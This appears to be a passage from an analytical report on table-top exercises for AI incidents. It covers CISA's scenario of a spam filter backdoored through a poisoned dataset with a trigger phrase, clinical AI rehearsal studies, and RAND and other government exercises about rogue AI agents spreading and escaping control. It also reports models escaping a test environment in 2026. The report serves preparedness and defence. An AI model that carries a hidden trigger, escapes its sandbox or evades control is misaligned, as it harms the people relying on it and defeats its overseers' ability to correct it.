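Suppose the filter would have given a phishing message odds of 100 to 1 of being spam, or a 99% probability. Adding the phrase cuts the odds to 100 ÷ 501, or about 0.2 to 1, a probability of 17%, and the message goes through. The attacker needed to poison only 0.5% of the training data. The filter's scores hardly change for e-mail without the phrase, so if the data scientists test it on 10,000 old messages, none of which mentions a parking review, they will get almost the same accuracy as before.

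A modern filter built on a language model can learn the same association without counting phrases. It is also harder to inspect, because it has no table of phrases where someone might notice a strange entry.

Once players know about the dataset, they have to choose how to respond. Deleting the file doesn't fix the filter, which has already learned from it. Blocking messages with the trigger phrase helps at once, but the attacker may have planted a second phrase. The reliable repair is to retrain the filter from a clean starting point, but the company needs a record of which data went into each version to do that.

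The dataset is also public, so other companies may have the same backdoor. Warning them and whoever maintains the dataset would be the kind of information sharing that interests CISA, but a plan written only for the company's own recovery has no step for it. The company also has little to gain from sharing, and its lawyers may see considerable risk in it.

The players learn about the poisoned data only because it is written into the story, as with FakeFinder's bias. Real investigators might never find the phrase, and the company could believe for months that it had simply trained a poor filter.

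### The counterfeit chat model

The second problem is a counterfeit chat model. It passes for a genuine one, and it leaks what its users type.

Many companies have no list of the models their staff use or where they got them. Without one, they can't tell who used the counterfeit, or for how long. They may also not know what leaked. If the insurer's staff had used such a model, their queries might have included a customer's medical history, pasted in for a summary, or a draft of a legal settlement. To find out, the insurer would need its own record of what staff typed, and it may have chosen not to keep one to protect their privacy.

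This incident is in some ways easier to handle than the poisoned filter. Private information has reached an outsider, which is what ordinary data-breach plans are for, and the company can simply remove the model. The poisoned filter made wrong decisions but leaked nothing by itself, so an ordinary plan is less useful for it.

Connecting the two attacks could also lead players to assume a single attacker, because both came through something the company obtained from outside. That may be right, but a team that settles on it early could stop looking for other explanations and could give investigators a theory instead of the evidence they need.

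### Day 21 and disclosure

On day 21 of the story, the company's security leaders have to brief the board. Three weeks is realistic, since Brennen warns that finding the cause of an AI incident can take that long. The inject exposes teams that can describe the technical fault but not what it means for the business, and teams that hide their uncertainty. A director will want to know whether the problem is over. An honest answer might be that the known trigger no longer works and the new filter has passed its tests, but that the team can't be sure because the old filter passed its tests too.

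An exercise can also show whether anyone has worked out what the board needs to decide. At the insurer, the directors might have to choose between paying for a filter trained on checked data and going back to a commercial product. A briefing that contains only a timeline of events wouldn't give them the information they need to choose.

The last decisions are whom to tell about the incident, when, and how much to disclose. Customers whose details leaked have a clear claim to be told. It is less clear how to disclose the problem with the filter, because the people who most need the information are strangers who used the same dataset. Publishing the trigger phrase would let them check their own filters, but it would also give other criminals a way past any poisoned filter still in use. The company could tell the dataset's maintainers and the government first, then wait some days before telling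 the public. To do this, it should know whom to call before day 22.

### Government players who know nothing

Government players join the exercise in its third module, knowing nothing about the first two. This is CISA's most useful design choice, and it avoids a common flaw of table-top exercises. Usually the facilitator reads each development to the whole room, so the person playing the regulator hears about the poisoned dataset at the same moment as the engineers and gives advice that a real regulator could not have given, because nobody would have told them yet.

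With the government players uninformed, everything they know has to come from the companies. That tests several things at once:

- whether the companies get in touch at all, and how late
- what they leave out, whether because of legal advice, embarrassment or a belief that it does not matter
- whether an official who knows little about machine learning asks for the important detail, such as the name of the dataset
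- what the government can offer in return.

A facilitator could measure the loss. Before the module starts, the exercise staff write down, say, ten facts that another company would need to protect itself. At the end, they count how many the government players know. If the companies have described the phishing in detail but never named the dataset, the government can warn others only about phishing, and they have already had such warnings. CISA has published no such count.

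Sharing information in the exercise was probably easier than it would be in a real incident. The companies sent people who wanted to cooperate, the incident was invented, and no customer was going to sue over anything they disclosed. A lawyer facing a real leak would be more careful. A smooth exchange would therefore be weak evidence that companies would share information when the stakes are real, though losing information even under these conditions would be worrying.

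Any organisation can copy the idea at almost no cost. The insurer could keep its communications officer and a board member out of the room for the first hour of the storm scenario, then bring them in and have the claims team explain the situation. Anything they misunderstand in the exercise, they would probably also misunderstand in a real storm.

### What participants said they learned

The most concrete lesson came from Clayton Romans, an associate director at JCDC, who told Axios that the exercise had helped CISA work out whom to contact at each company when something happens to an AI system, and had helped the companies in the same way. This is a finding about the real organisations, and nobody could have written it into the script beforehand.

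A participant from Cisco gave the fullest company account in a blog post. The participant's main points were that early detection depends on ways to share information quickly and securely, that companies and government must trust each other before an incident, and that exercises should be regular. The participant also stressed the AI supply chain, meaning the outside models, datasets and code that go into a company's system, because attackers increasingly target open-source models and libraries.

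The supply-chain lesson is sound, but it is weak evidence that the exercise discovered anything. CISA had built the scenario around a poisoned dataset and a counterfeit model, so participants were bound to think about supply chains.

Kyle Wilhoit, who directs threat research at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, told Axios that discussing current threats and speculating about future ones had helped the group identify possible new threats. Neither he nor Axios named any of them in the article.

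The statements in CISA's press release, published the day after the exercise, are less useful. Most offer general praise for cooperation. Jonathan Dambrot, the chief executive of Cranium, spoke of the insights "we will gain", which suggests that the company had not yet drawn any. Several of the firms quoted also sell the kind of protection that the exercise made look necessary. No participant has publicly described a failure by their own organisation, such as spending an hour looking for the person who could restore an old model, though they may well have found some. Companies have little reason to reveal such failures to competitors and the FBI, and the no-fault setting encourages candour only if what people say stays private.

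### From the exercises to the playbook

The second exercise took place in September 2024 at Scale AI, a San Francisco company that prepares training data, and simulated an incident in financial services. This time CISA had a draft of the playbook to test. The participants were AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure who were adding AI to their own systems, and some of them would have to follow the playbook. This exercise was probably the larger of the two, since CISA puts the total for both at about 150 specialists.

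CISA published the result in January 2025, less than a week before the change of administration. The name had changed from "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook" to "AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook", and the final version covers vulnerabilities (weaknesses that may not have been exploited yet) as well as incidents. According to CISA, it guides JCDC's partners on sharing such information voluntarily and explains what the agency may do with the reports it receives. It is meant for companies that develop, supply or adopt AI.

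Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said that the participants' insights had shaped the playbook, and the agency says the scenarios helped to refine it. Two parts of the playbook fit the exercises well. It explains what CISA does with a report, which any company in the third module would ask before handing anything over. It also gives reports a settled route, which addresses the problem Romans described, that neither side knew whom to call.

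The playbook fits the exercises well, but that does not show that its ideas came from them. The day after the first exercise, CISA was already describing a playbook that would help government, industry and foreign partners coordinate their responses, so it had chosen the main subject before it could have drawn lessons from the exercise. The same announcement listed infrastructure operators among the people JCDC wanted to work with, so the idea of including them did not come from the second exercise. Tracing a particular instruction to an exercise would require the draft that participants tested, their comments and the changes that followed. CISA has published the scenarios and the final playbook, but no draft and no after-action report.

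The playbook leaves out much of what the scenario tests, such as who may switch off a filter, how to check a dataset before fine-tuning, and what to tell the board on day 21. These are internal matters, and CISA was writing about cooperation between organisations. However, one of the four objectives was to identify improvements in the response plans of industry and government, and whatever the exercises revealed about those plans has stayed with the participants. Other companies may find the scenario more valuable than the playbook, because they can run it and find their own gaps.

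### The playbook since 2025

CISA promised in January 2025 to update the playbook regularly, but the first edition appears to be the only one so far. The organisation that produced it has since shrunk.

In July 2025, a contract with the consulting firm ICF expired before the Department of Homeland Security renewed it. JCDC went from more than 100 ICF contractors to 10, according to people who spoke anonymously to Cybersecurity Dive. JCDC had only a small federal staff, and the contractors wrote its memos, arranged its meetings and helped manage its relations with more than 100 government agencies. CISA said it was taking steps to avoid any effect on its work, but did not specify them.

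The loss matters particularly for a playbook about cooperation. If the main benefit of the first exercise was that people learned whom to call, much of that benefit disappears when those people leave. A written procedure remains, but a company that follows it still needs to reach somebody who understands what a poisoned dataset is.

Meanwhile, the government has been setting up other channels. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), where companies would share information about threats to AI. Cybersecurity Dive reported in February 2026 that the center was still in development. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). In July 2026, the administration unveiled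 Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate the patches. The Treasury houses it, and CISA is one of several supporting agencies, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

CISA's place in AI policy has also become less certain. In October, Geller (2026) wrote in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the agency was "nowhere to be seen" in the White House's new AI task force. A month later, experts quoted by Geller (2026) in *As the White House touts its AI task force* warned that without CISA, the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators, whom the agency had brought into its second exercise.

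The agency is still working on the subject. Its new strategic plan promises deeper partnerships, although *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) describes the agency as still recovering from major cuts to its workforce. In October 2026, CISA and the NSA also led new voluntary guidance for the developers of the most advanced models. According to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026), the guidance urges developers to strengthen their sandboxes, the closed environments in which they test models, so that the models cannot escape. The definition that CISA used in 2024 would not fit such an escape well, because a model could escape without an outside attacker.

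## Hospitals: rehearsing with a clinical AI tool before it goes live

The spam filter in CISA's scenario was faulty, even though it passed its tests. A clinical AI tool can contribute to harm without such a fault, because a doctor may dismiss a correct alert or feel reassured when no alert appears. Tests of the model alone won't find these problems. A hospital can look for them by having doctors try the tool on invented patients before it is used for real ones.

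### Fourteen doctors and one alert

An aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, can be fatal, and its symptoms often resemble those of much less serious conditions. *Acceptance, Barriers, and Facilitators to Implementing Artificial Intelligence–Based Decision Support Systems* (Fujimori, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool built to warn emergency doctors about it. The tool reads the patient's notes and vital signs as staff enter them, and estimates the probability of a dissection. The team developed it from the records of 27,550 emergency patients at one Japanese hospital.

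In March and April 2021, 14 physicians from two emergency departments tried the tool before any hospital used it on patients. Six were in their first two years of practice, five were emergency medicine residents and three were more senior. Each spent about an hour and a half on a video call. After a short introduction, they used a web version of the tool on written cases, some typical of the disease and some not. They then filled in a questionnaire and gave an interview of 40 to 60 minutes.

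The model's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.901. This means that, given one random patient with a dissection and one without, the model has about a 90% chance of giving the patient with the dissection the higher score. Guessing would achieve an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would achieve 1. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.840 to 0.962, which is fairly wide for so many records, probably because few of the patients had the disease.

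A tool with a good AUROC can still give mostly false alerts, because the share that are right also depends on how common the disease is and where the designers set the threshold. This tool shows an alert when the estimated probability of a dissection passes 9%, or when it changes sharply. A low threshold makes sense for a disease that can kill, but if the estimates are accurate, about 91 of every 100 patients who only just cross it do not have a dissection.

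### What the doctors worried about

The questionnaire results were mildly favourable. On a five-point scale, the physicians rated the tool 4.07 for usefulness in their job, but only 3.14 for helping them work faster. The interviews were more informative about what might go wrong.

Six physicians said the tool was unnecessary for typical cases, in which they would suspect a dissection anyway. Those with at least three years' experience expected doctors to ignore such alerts. The danger is alert fatigue, in which staff see so many unhelpful alerts that they start to dismiss useful ones too. One resident thought the screen was simple enough for a single disease but would become intrusive if the tool covered many.

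Two physicians worried that an alert for dissection could bias diagnosis by fixing a doctor's attention on that disease when the patient has another. Fujimori and colleagues also report concern that a doctor might stop considering dissection when no alert appears.

Participants also raised the risk that the tool would disrupt their work. One senior physician noticed that it slowed typing a little, and was most concerned that it might freeze or, "even worse", stop. A participant had previously seen the installation of a new system fail and disrupt clinical work.

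The paper calls system performance and compatibility "significant barriers", but all 14 physicians said that the tool would fit into their existing work, and only one raised the slower typing. That one comment may be enough reason for a hospital preparing to install the tool to investigate, because an engineer can check the typing speed the same afternoon. The favourable answers deserve more caution, since the interviewers belonged to the team that had built the tool and nobody on the video call had other patients waiting.

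This was a vignette study, in which people respond to short written cases. Like a table-top exercise, it used invented patients and included a structured discussion afterwards. But the physicians did not have to agree on a response with colleagues, and there were no injects and no response plan to check. They could discuss failures they feared but did not have to handle one, and Fujimori and colleagues do not describe making the tool give a wrong answer on purpose.

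### One study in 20

Even this much rehearsal is rare in the published research. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) examined how 20 studies had evaluated such tools. Eight evaluated them in live or prospective use, and seven relied only on old records. Only one, the Japanese study, used simulation before live use. The review covers only emergency departments and stops at February 2025. Hospitals may also rehearse without publishing the results, so rehearsal could be more common than these figures suggest.

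Some hospitals discover similar problems only after a tool goes live. In another reviewed study, researchers interviewed 16 emergency clinicians about a tool already in use that flags older patients at risk of falling. The clinicians described trouble with the timing of the alerts and misconceptions about referrals. One of the Japanese residents had also failed to understand the timing of an alert, but the developers could still change it before the tool was used with patients. The study of the residents was done too early to show whether they did, or whether it helped.

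### Losing every system at once

Hospitals have published more about rehearsing the loss of their computers. At UHN, a group of Toronto hospitals, nearly 50 leaders took part in a table-top exercise in which clinical staff lose access to Epic, the electronic records system, on a very busy day. According to the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Operation Vital Signs National Cybersecurity Exercise Summary Recap* (2026), the first national table-top exercise designed for the US health sector took place over two days in July 2026 and dealt with how a widespread disruption would affect critical functions and patient safety.

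The most detailed account, *Resilienz gegen IT-Angriffe an Kliniken* (Pfenninger, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023), describes a May 2022 exercise at Ulm University Hospital in Germany that compressed the first 72 hours after a ransomware attack into three hours. The hospital's command team worked through incoming messages, much as in a table-top exercise, while the data centre, radiology, the clinical laboratory and the pharmacy carried out their fallback procedures. Because the hospital could not switch off its network, a second shift in these departments worked with disconnected equipment and paper forms while the first looked after real patients.

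Most of the improvement came before the exercise began. Staff spent eight months finding out which processes depended on IT and writing a fallback for each. At the start, 1.7% of units had a written plan for an IT failure, and by the time of the exercise 86.7% did. Pfenninger and colleagues consider this preparation more important than the exercise.

The exercise found faults that the planning had missed. The hospital had about 170 emergency phones on an outside network, but reception was unreliable in parts of the buildings. A video conference planned for the end never took place, because too many of the phones could not connect to the internet. The hospital has since bought new phones.

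*Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a different format, which Yongin Severance Hospital in South Korea tried in July 2024. Sixty staff sat at computers and guided seven simulated outpatients through a virtual copy of the hospital, from registration to payment. The records and ordering systems were down, so staff prescribed through an emergency program that ran on the hospital's internal messaging system. All seven patients completed their visits, in 25 to 47 minutes each. But unlike the normal system, the program did not label orders as laboratory, pharmacy or radiology, and staff wanted a better way to find the patients assigned to them.

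The perfect completion rate is less impressive because the same 60 people had taken part in the previous year's training, and the scenario assumed that the network and internal messaging still worked. An attack like the one in the Ulm scenario, which also disabled the digital phone system, could easily shut down the emergency program along with the systems it was meant to replace.

Both hospitals' fallbacks therefore depended on phone reception or a working network, which planners had taken for granted. Staff also need to be used to a fallback. In Ulm, the blood bank coped best because it still worked mainly on paper, while the hospital's departments on average had to expect their capacity to fall to between a quarter and a third of normal.

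For a diagnostic AI tool, the fallback is usually a doctor who decides without it. This is probably easier than bringing back paper forms when the tool is new, but it may not be after some years. Di Palma, Scendoni and colleagues (2025) warn in *Integrating enterprise risk management to address AI‐related risks in healthcare* that physicians may not be ready to step in when an automated system fails, though they offer hypothetical examples and no measurements.

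### Wrong but still running

When Epic's electronic health record system goes down, hundreds of people notice within minutes. The weaknesses of Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, were much harder to see. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (2026) describes how researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, when hospitals across the United States were already using it. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that the developer had reported. It caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and about seven out of eight alerts were false.

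A doctor on one ward had little chance of working this out, because doctors expect some false alerts from any such tool and a missed case looks like an ordinary difficult diagnosis. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (2026) also discusses a pneumonia model that had partly learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. It did well on images from the hospitals that had supplied its training data and worse elsewhere, so those hospitals would have had no reason to doubt it.

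A tool can also get worse after it goes live. In a study covered by Saleem and colleagues, the accuracy of a model that predicts hospital admissions fell from 83% to 74% in real use. That is nine more errors per 100 patients, spread over many doctors and shifts. Only three of the 20 tools whose technical details they compared had any provision for updates or maintenance.

People may keep following a faulty device despite visible evidence against it. In *Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment*, Willing, Dresen and colleagues (2021) put 20 intensive-care nurses, one at a time, on a mock ward in Germany. The nurses believed the study was about improving workflows. Each looked after three patients, played by actors. The experimenters made the monitors show dangerously low blood pressure, first for one patient, then for two and three, and finally for all six beds on the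 ward, while the actors showed no sign of it.

No nurse rejected the readings until all six alarms were sounding. Twelve nurses then rejected them, many after hints from a colleague who was in on the experiment. Of the other eight, four were unsure and gave up, and four continued treatment that would have harmed real patients. A manual blood pressure cuff was next to one of the beds, but only five nurses took a manual reading. One of those five saw that the readings did not match, could not explain why, and stopped doing anything.

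The study shows why a fallback is not enough, although the monitors contained no AI and a false alarm differs from bad advice. In an outage, everyone can see from the blank screen that they need the paper forms, but the nurses had no reason to use the cuff until they had decided for themselves that the monitor was wrong.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, showed 38 intensive-care physicians six simulated sepsis patients each, with drug and fluid doses supposedly recommended by an AI system. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made two of the six unsafe. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting requests for a senior opinion. They also said they would stop 29% of the safe ones.

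Doctors would probably do worse in practice than these figures suggest. The unsafe doses were extreme, there was no time pressure, and the experimenters asked physicians outright whether they would stop each recommendation, which nobody does on a real ward. The experiment also tested only bad advice shown on a screen. If the dissection tool misses a patient, the doctor sees no alert to reject.

### The exercise nobody seems to have published

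There appears to be no published table-top exercise in which a clinical model gives wrong answers while it keeps running. Hospitals may have held some privately. The studies above suggest what one could look like, and it would need little more than a room and an afternoon. For a hospital that uses a dissection tool, the injects might be:

- Monday: a patient whom the hospital sent home on Friday returns with a dissection. The tool gave no alert on Friday.
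- Tuesday: a nurse mentions that alerts have been rare since the new triage form came in.
- Wednesday: the supplier replies that the tool is online and working normally.
- Thursday, 19:00: the night doctor asks whether to go on using it.

None of these messages confirms a fault. The participants have to decide how much evidence they need, who may switch the tool off, and what to tell doctors who have come to rely on it. Meanwhile, an engineer could test whether the form matters by entering old cases in the new format.

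They would also have to decide which patients to call back. The hospital would have to review patients who have received no alert since the day the triage form changed, which could mean nearly everyone seen in the emergency department in that time. After an outage, by contrast, the hospital knows when the system failed and when it returned.

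## AI agents out of control: exercises for government by RAND and others

RAND, the institute behind the Cold War Game, has run exercises about a crisis caused by AI agents. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world, so nobody can switch them off the way a hospital can switch off a diagnostic tool it distrusts. The players act as the officials who would advise the US president.

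RAND calls the method "The Day After". Its researchers used it to study nuclear proliferation and then, in the 1990s, a crisis over attacks on information systems. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes that crisis. The current series is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. RAND has run hundreds of these simulations, according to its page on the *"Day After" AGI Games*.

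Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four runs of one scenario, "Robot Insurgency", over two months starting in spring 2025. They expect the US government to make much of its AGI policy during crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain to decide most of it beforehand. The exercises were meant to show what officials would need in such a crisis.

### Two hours, two turns

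Participants play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. Because a session lasts two hours, needs only 10 to 16 players and requires no preparation from them, RAND can repeat it with many different groups. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players must assume that technology, world politics and known security weaknesses are much the same as today.

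In the first turn, a cyberattack of unknown origin has hit computer-controlled machines, including self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and an intelligence assessment reports similar attacks in other countries.

The second turn takes place a week later. Players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own, have spread worldwide and are taking control of factories. The agents do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

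In each turn, an expert briefs the group, and the players discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have drawn up. Smith and colleagues only outline these options. Those in the first turn include military action against a state that seems to be involved and shutting down digital systems to contain the damage. In the second turn, players decide what else to do now that they know about the agents.

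RAND wrote both turns in advance, so the second is the same whatever the group advised in the first. Players who wanted to shut everything down still find the agents everywhere a week later in the scenario. At the end, the facilitator asks the players to reconsider their first advice. Some groups also discussed what could have prevented the crisis.

The 50 players across the four runs were 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth group consisted entirely of officials, three of them current or former principals, the most senior rank in RAND's count, while the third had one government staff member and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. The fourth group's doubts about what the government can do should therefore count for more than the third's, but Smith and colleagues mostly pool the results.

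### The attacker decides the response

All four groups discussed who was behind the attack, and their preferred response depended heavily on the answer. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also discourage a move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. A government would struggle to mobilise its forces in the Taiwan Strait while seeking close cooperation from Beijing.

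Players therefore looked for "no-regret" options, steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. "No-regret" seems optimistic for isolating data centres, since that might cut a hospital off from its patient records.

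The report then lists seven capabilities and five playbooks that players wanted. Several overlap, and some came up in more groups than others.

| What players wanted | Groups that raised it |
|---|---|
| Shutting down selected machines, together with the companies that make and run them | All four |
| Faster analysis of AI-enabled attacks, including who is behind them | All four |
| A way to attack the rogue agent | All four |
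| Backup systems for infrastructure such as finance, food and health care | All four |
| A back channel to China and plans for wider diplomacy | All four |
| A plan to go on developing AI for cyberdefence during an attack | All four, though not every player |
| A plan for what to tell the public | Two |
| Communications that would still be secure | One |
| Ways to deter states from exploiting the crisis | Not stated |
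| Rules of engagement for a new kind of enemy | Not stated |

The number of groups that raised a point is a poor guide to its importance. In the second turn, all four groups recommended responses that required coordinating with companies, allies and the public, but only one pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the phone and internet networks needed for this. If the other three missed this problem, their plans might have failed as soon as they tried to contact anyone.

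Players disagreed most clearly about the role of civilians. In the two groups that discussed it, some players wanted the public to help, if necessary by destroying machines that could become dangerous. Others objected that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Neither group settled the matter. Smith and colleagues do not report what each group finally advised the president, so readers cannot tell whether, for example, experienced officials were quicker than analysts to blame China.

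Players also had little idea what to unplug. They wanted a list of the most vulnerable infrastructure and, without one, fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. Those sectors, such as energy and health care, are far too broad for a shutdown order. This may be the most useful finding because, like the missing contacts in CISA's exercise, it did not come from the script. However, some agency may have a suitable list that nobody in the room had heard of, particularly as two-thirds of the players were analysts.

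### What the authors made of it

RAND's analysts inferred some of the needs in the report. Note-takers recorded both what players asked for and what their discussion seemed to imply. For example, players asked which machines they could shut down without shutting down all of them. From this, the analysts inferred that the government needs to know which such machines are in use across the country and how to work with the companies responsible, and that the machines may need off switches and manual backups.

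Smith and colleagues describe the items on the list as possible areas for research and investment, without recommending that the government buy or build them all, and they give no costs. They mostly propose more exercises, which would run the scenario again with better-developed options, give some players rapid attribution or better-protected infrastructure, and have others criticise draft playbooks.

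This would be an improvement because it could show whether what players asked for would help. If a group learned on the first day that AI agents were responsible and still spent an hour arguing about China, faster attribution would solve less than the first four groups thought.

Rich Girven, who works on the series at RAND, says practical recommendations are supposed to come later, from a comparison across scenarios. The comparison matters because a hidden attacker makes players want attribution, just as CISA's poisoned dataset made them think about supply chains. In ten exercises that Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe in another *Infinite Potential* report, 119 participants dealt with an AI-generated virus that causes a pandemic, and their highest priority was better biological surveillance. Four runs of one scenario are too few to show a general weakness, but a need that came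 up in both scenarios would be better evidence of one.

### A report that may be false

A simulation by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, begins much earlier in a crisis. IST held it on 8 April 2025, alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. Players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company, according to IST's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). Loss of control means people can no longer stop or correct an AI system that is acting outside its permitted limits.

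Players took the roles of US bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and of foreign actors including China. As the scenario unfolded, they learned of signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and the possibility that China had achieved AGI. They had to work out how to check the intelligence, how strongly to respond, and what the law allowed.

IST has not published the number of players or what they decided. One player, Peter Huang, said afterwards, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". He also doubted that anyone could write a plan covering every such crisis. IST concluded that current models of crisis response may not suit threats this fast and ambiguous. One session with no comparison could not support a much stronger conclusion.

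In IST's scenario, officials must first decide whether anything has happened. As an invented example, a company employee tells a friend in government that a model has copied files to an outside server, but the company says it is looking into a routine fault. If officials do nothing, they may lose the only days when the problem is small. If they treat it as an emergency, they may damage a company over a rumour, or alarm China. Participants in Robot Insurgency don't face this problem, because 26 people are dead and everyone agrees that there is an emergency.

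### What has already gone wrong

Two other exercises involve dangerous AI that people are still directing. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France that used the Day After method, with 15 to 20 senior officials at a time playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for cyberattacks. Then a rival company releases an equally capable model that anyone can download, so the government can no longer limit the damage by pressuring one developer.

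The US Army held an exercise with Cyber Command and executives from 14 technology companies, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported in May. In the scenario, set in 2027, an adversary uses AI to launch repeated waves of attacks on the Army's networks, which adapt to the Army's defences.

Each scenario assumes that some protections have failed and leaves others for the players to use.

| Exercise | What has failed at the start | What players have to work out |
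|---|---|---|
| RAND, Robot Insurgency | Control of the agents, early detection, and the defences of vehicles, power and water | Who attacked, and later how to stop agents whose aims are unknown |
| IST | Possibly nothing, though the government has no reliable account of events at the company | Whether a model is out of control and whether a foreign state is involved |
| RAND Europe, FlowGPT | The safeguards against criminal use of the model | Whether this is a national crisis, and how to treat a developer that the state has funded |
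| US Army | Deterrence of the adversary | How much the defence should depend on human decisions |

RAND's scenario, Robot Insurgency, assumes the most failures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) suggests that loss of control would probably not happen overnight, with a hostile takeover of cyberspace and a dramatic blackout, but Robot Insurgency is close to that. A government may well want to rehearse the worst case even if it isn't the likeliest, but this scenario begins after the period when intervention would have been easiest. RAND's players could advise the president on fighting the agents, but they had no chance to ask a company to pause a model that was behaving oddly.

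A workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 began at an even earlier stage. Canada's Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, brought together about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives for a day. They considered five possible states of AI in 2030, one of which included a superintelligence that nobody can control. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, lists the recommendations that participants raised, including that nobody should develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the global risk to be tolerable. Participants in an exercise set a week after the agents have spread will not suggest that, except perhaps when they look back at the end.

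### Testing the government

Exercises like RAND's can show whether officials act before they know who or what caused an incident, and whether they agree on who has the authority to take a power station off the network. They can also show whether anyone knows which systems to disconnect first and what else would stop working as a result. Only a live drill would show whether the emergency contact listed for the power company is up to date.

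Communication with companies is harder to test when no companies take part. All four of RAND's groups wanted to work with the firms that make and run the AI systems, but the report lists only officials and analysts among the players. The information-warfare exercises of the 1990s included people from the telecommunications industry. RAND could likewise include people from AI companies, or copy CISA's design and have someone from an AI company join later with information the officials lack.

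None of these exercises tests the AI, just as CISA's did not test a spam filter. The agents in Robot Insurgency spread, seize factories and stay silent because RAND's researchers decided that they would. Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue agent because the agents had already spread so far in the scenario. That is a sensible reaction to the scenario, but it is very little evidence of whether real agents could spread so far.

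Discussion also could not show whether the players' solutions would work. In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the agents, and their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses the technical merits of an electromagnetic pulse and two other drastic options. Vermeer had co-written the report on the exercises, but he chose the three options because they might work worldwide and the United States could use them alone and quickly.

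The electromagnetic pulse would come from nuclear weapons exploded high above the Earth. At its strongest, it reaches 50,000 volts per metre, which would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna and could destroy the small components attached to it. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth of its strength, which would reduce the voltage in the antenna to about 50 volts. Data centres may have similar protection.

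Each explosion would also produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has roughly 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions.

Other nuclear powers could easily mistake these for the start of a war. The pulse might also do more damage to the people fighting the AI than to the AI.

Vermeer's other two options look little better. A global internet shutdown would cut off essential services and would probably be incomplete, because the network has so many alternative routes. A "hunter/killer" AI sent after the rogue one is speculative and might also escape control. Vermeer concludes that no existing tool is likely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread around the world. A player who suggests a pulse weapon in a two-hour session is unlikely to know this unless the briefing covers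 it.

One could object that these exercises are about governments and have little to do with AI. With small changes, the first turn of Robot Insurgency would work just as well for a human attacker, and RAND designed the scenario to cover state-controlled attacks. On this view, the agents are there to create an emergency, and the findings would be much the same if hackers had created it.

The usual reply is that AI systems in use fail within institutions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, concentrates on factors outside the model, such as where people deploy it, because the roles of a model's capabilities and tendencies are not yet well understood. An agent that can only draft e-mails can do much less harm than the same agent with access to a water company's controls. Somebody decides to give it that access, and somebody has to be able to revoke it. *The need for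 crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* calls the practical problem "fundamentally institutional" and cites, as one example, the question of who decides that an incident has become an international emergency.

The reply is a good reason to hold such exercises, but they still need technical facts. If the agents depend on a model that runs on one company's servers, the company could stop them all by blocking their accounts, and the government would mainly need to reach the right person there quickly. If the agents have copied the model to thousands of other computers, no company could stop them, and the government would have to consider shutting down networks or power.

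Whom to call and who needs authority depend on which of these is true. In Robot Insurgency the agents are beyond anyone's control, so its lessons about authority apply mainly to the second case. An improved version could leave the question open in the first turn to test whether anyone asks it.

Events in 2026, though far smaller in scale, have made the premise less hypothetical. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. Some sources, including Mapping Ignorance's *The 'WarGames' problem* (2026), dispute whether "rogue" is the right word.

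### Which findings later papers took up

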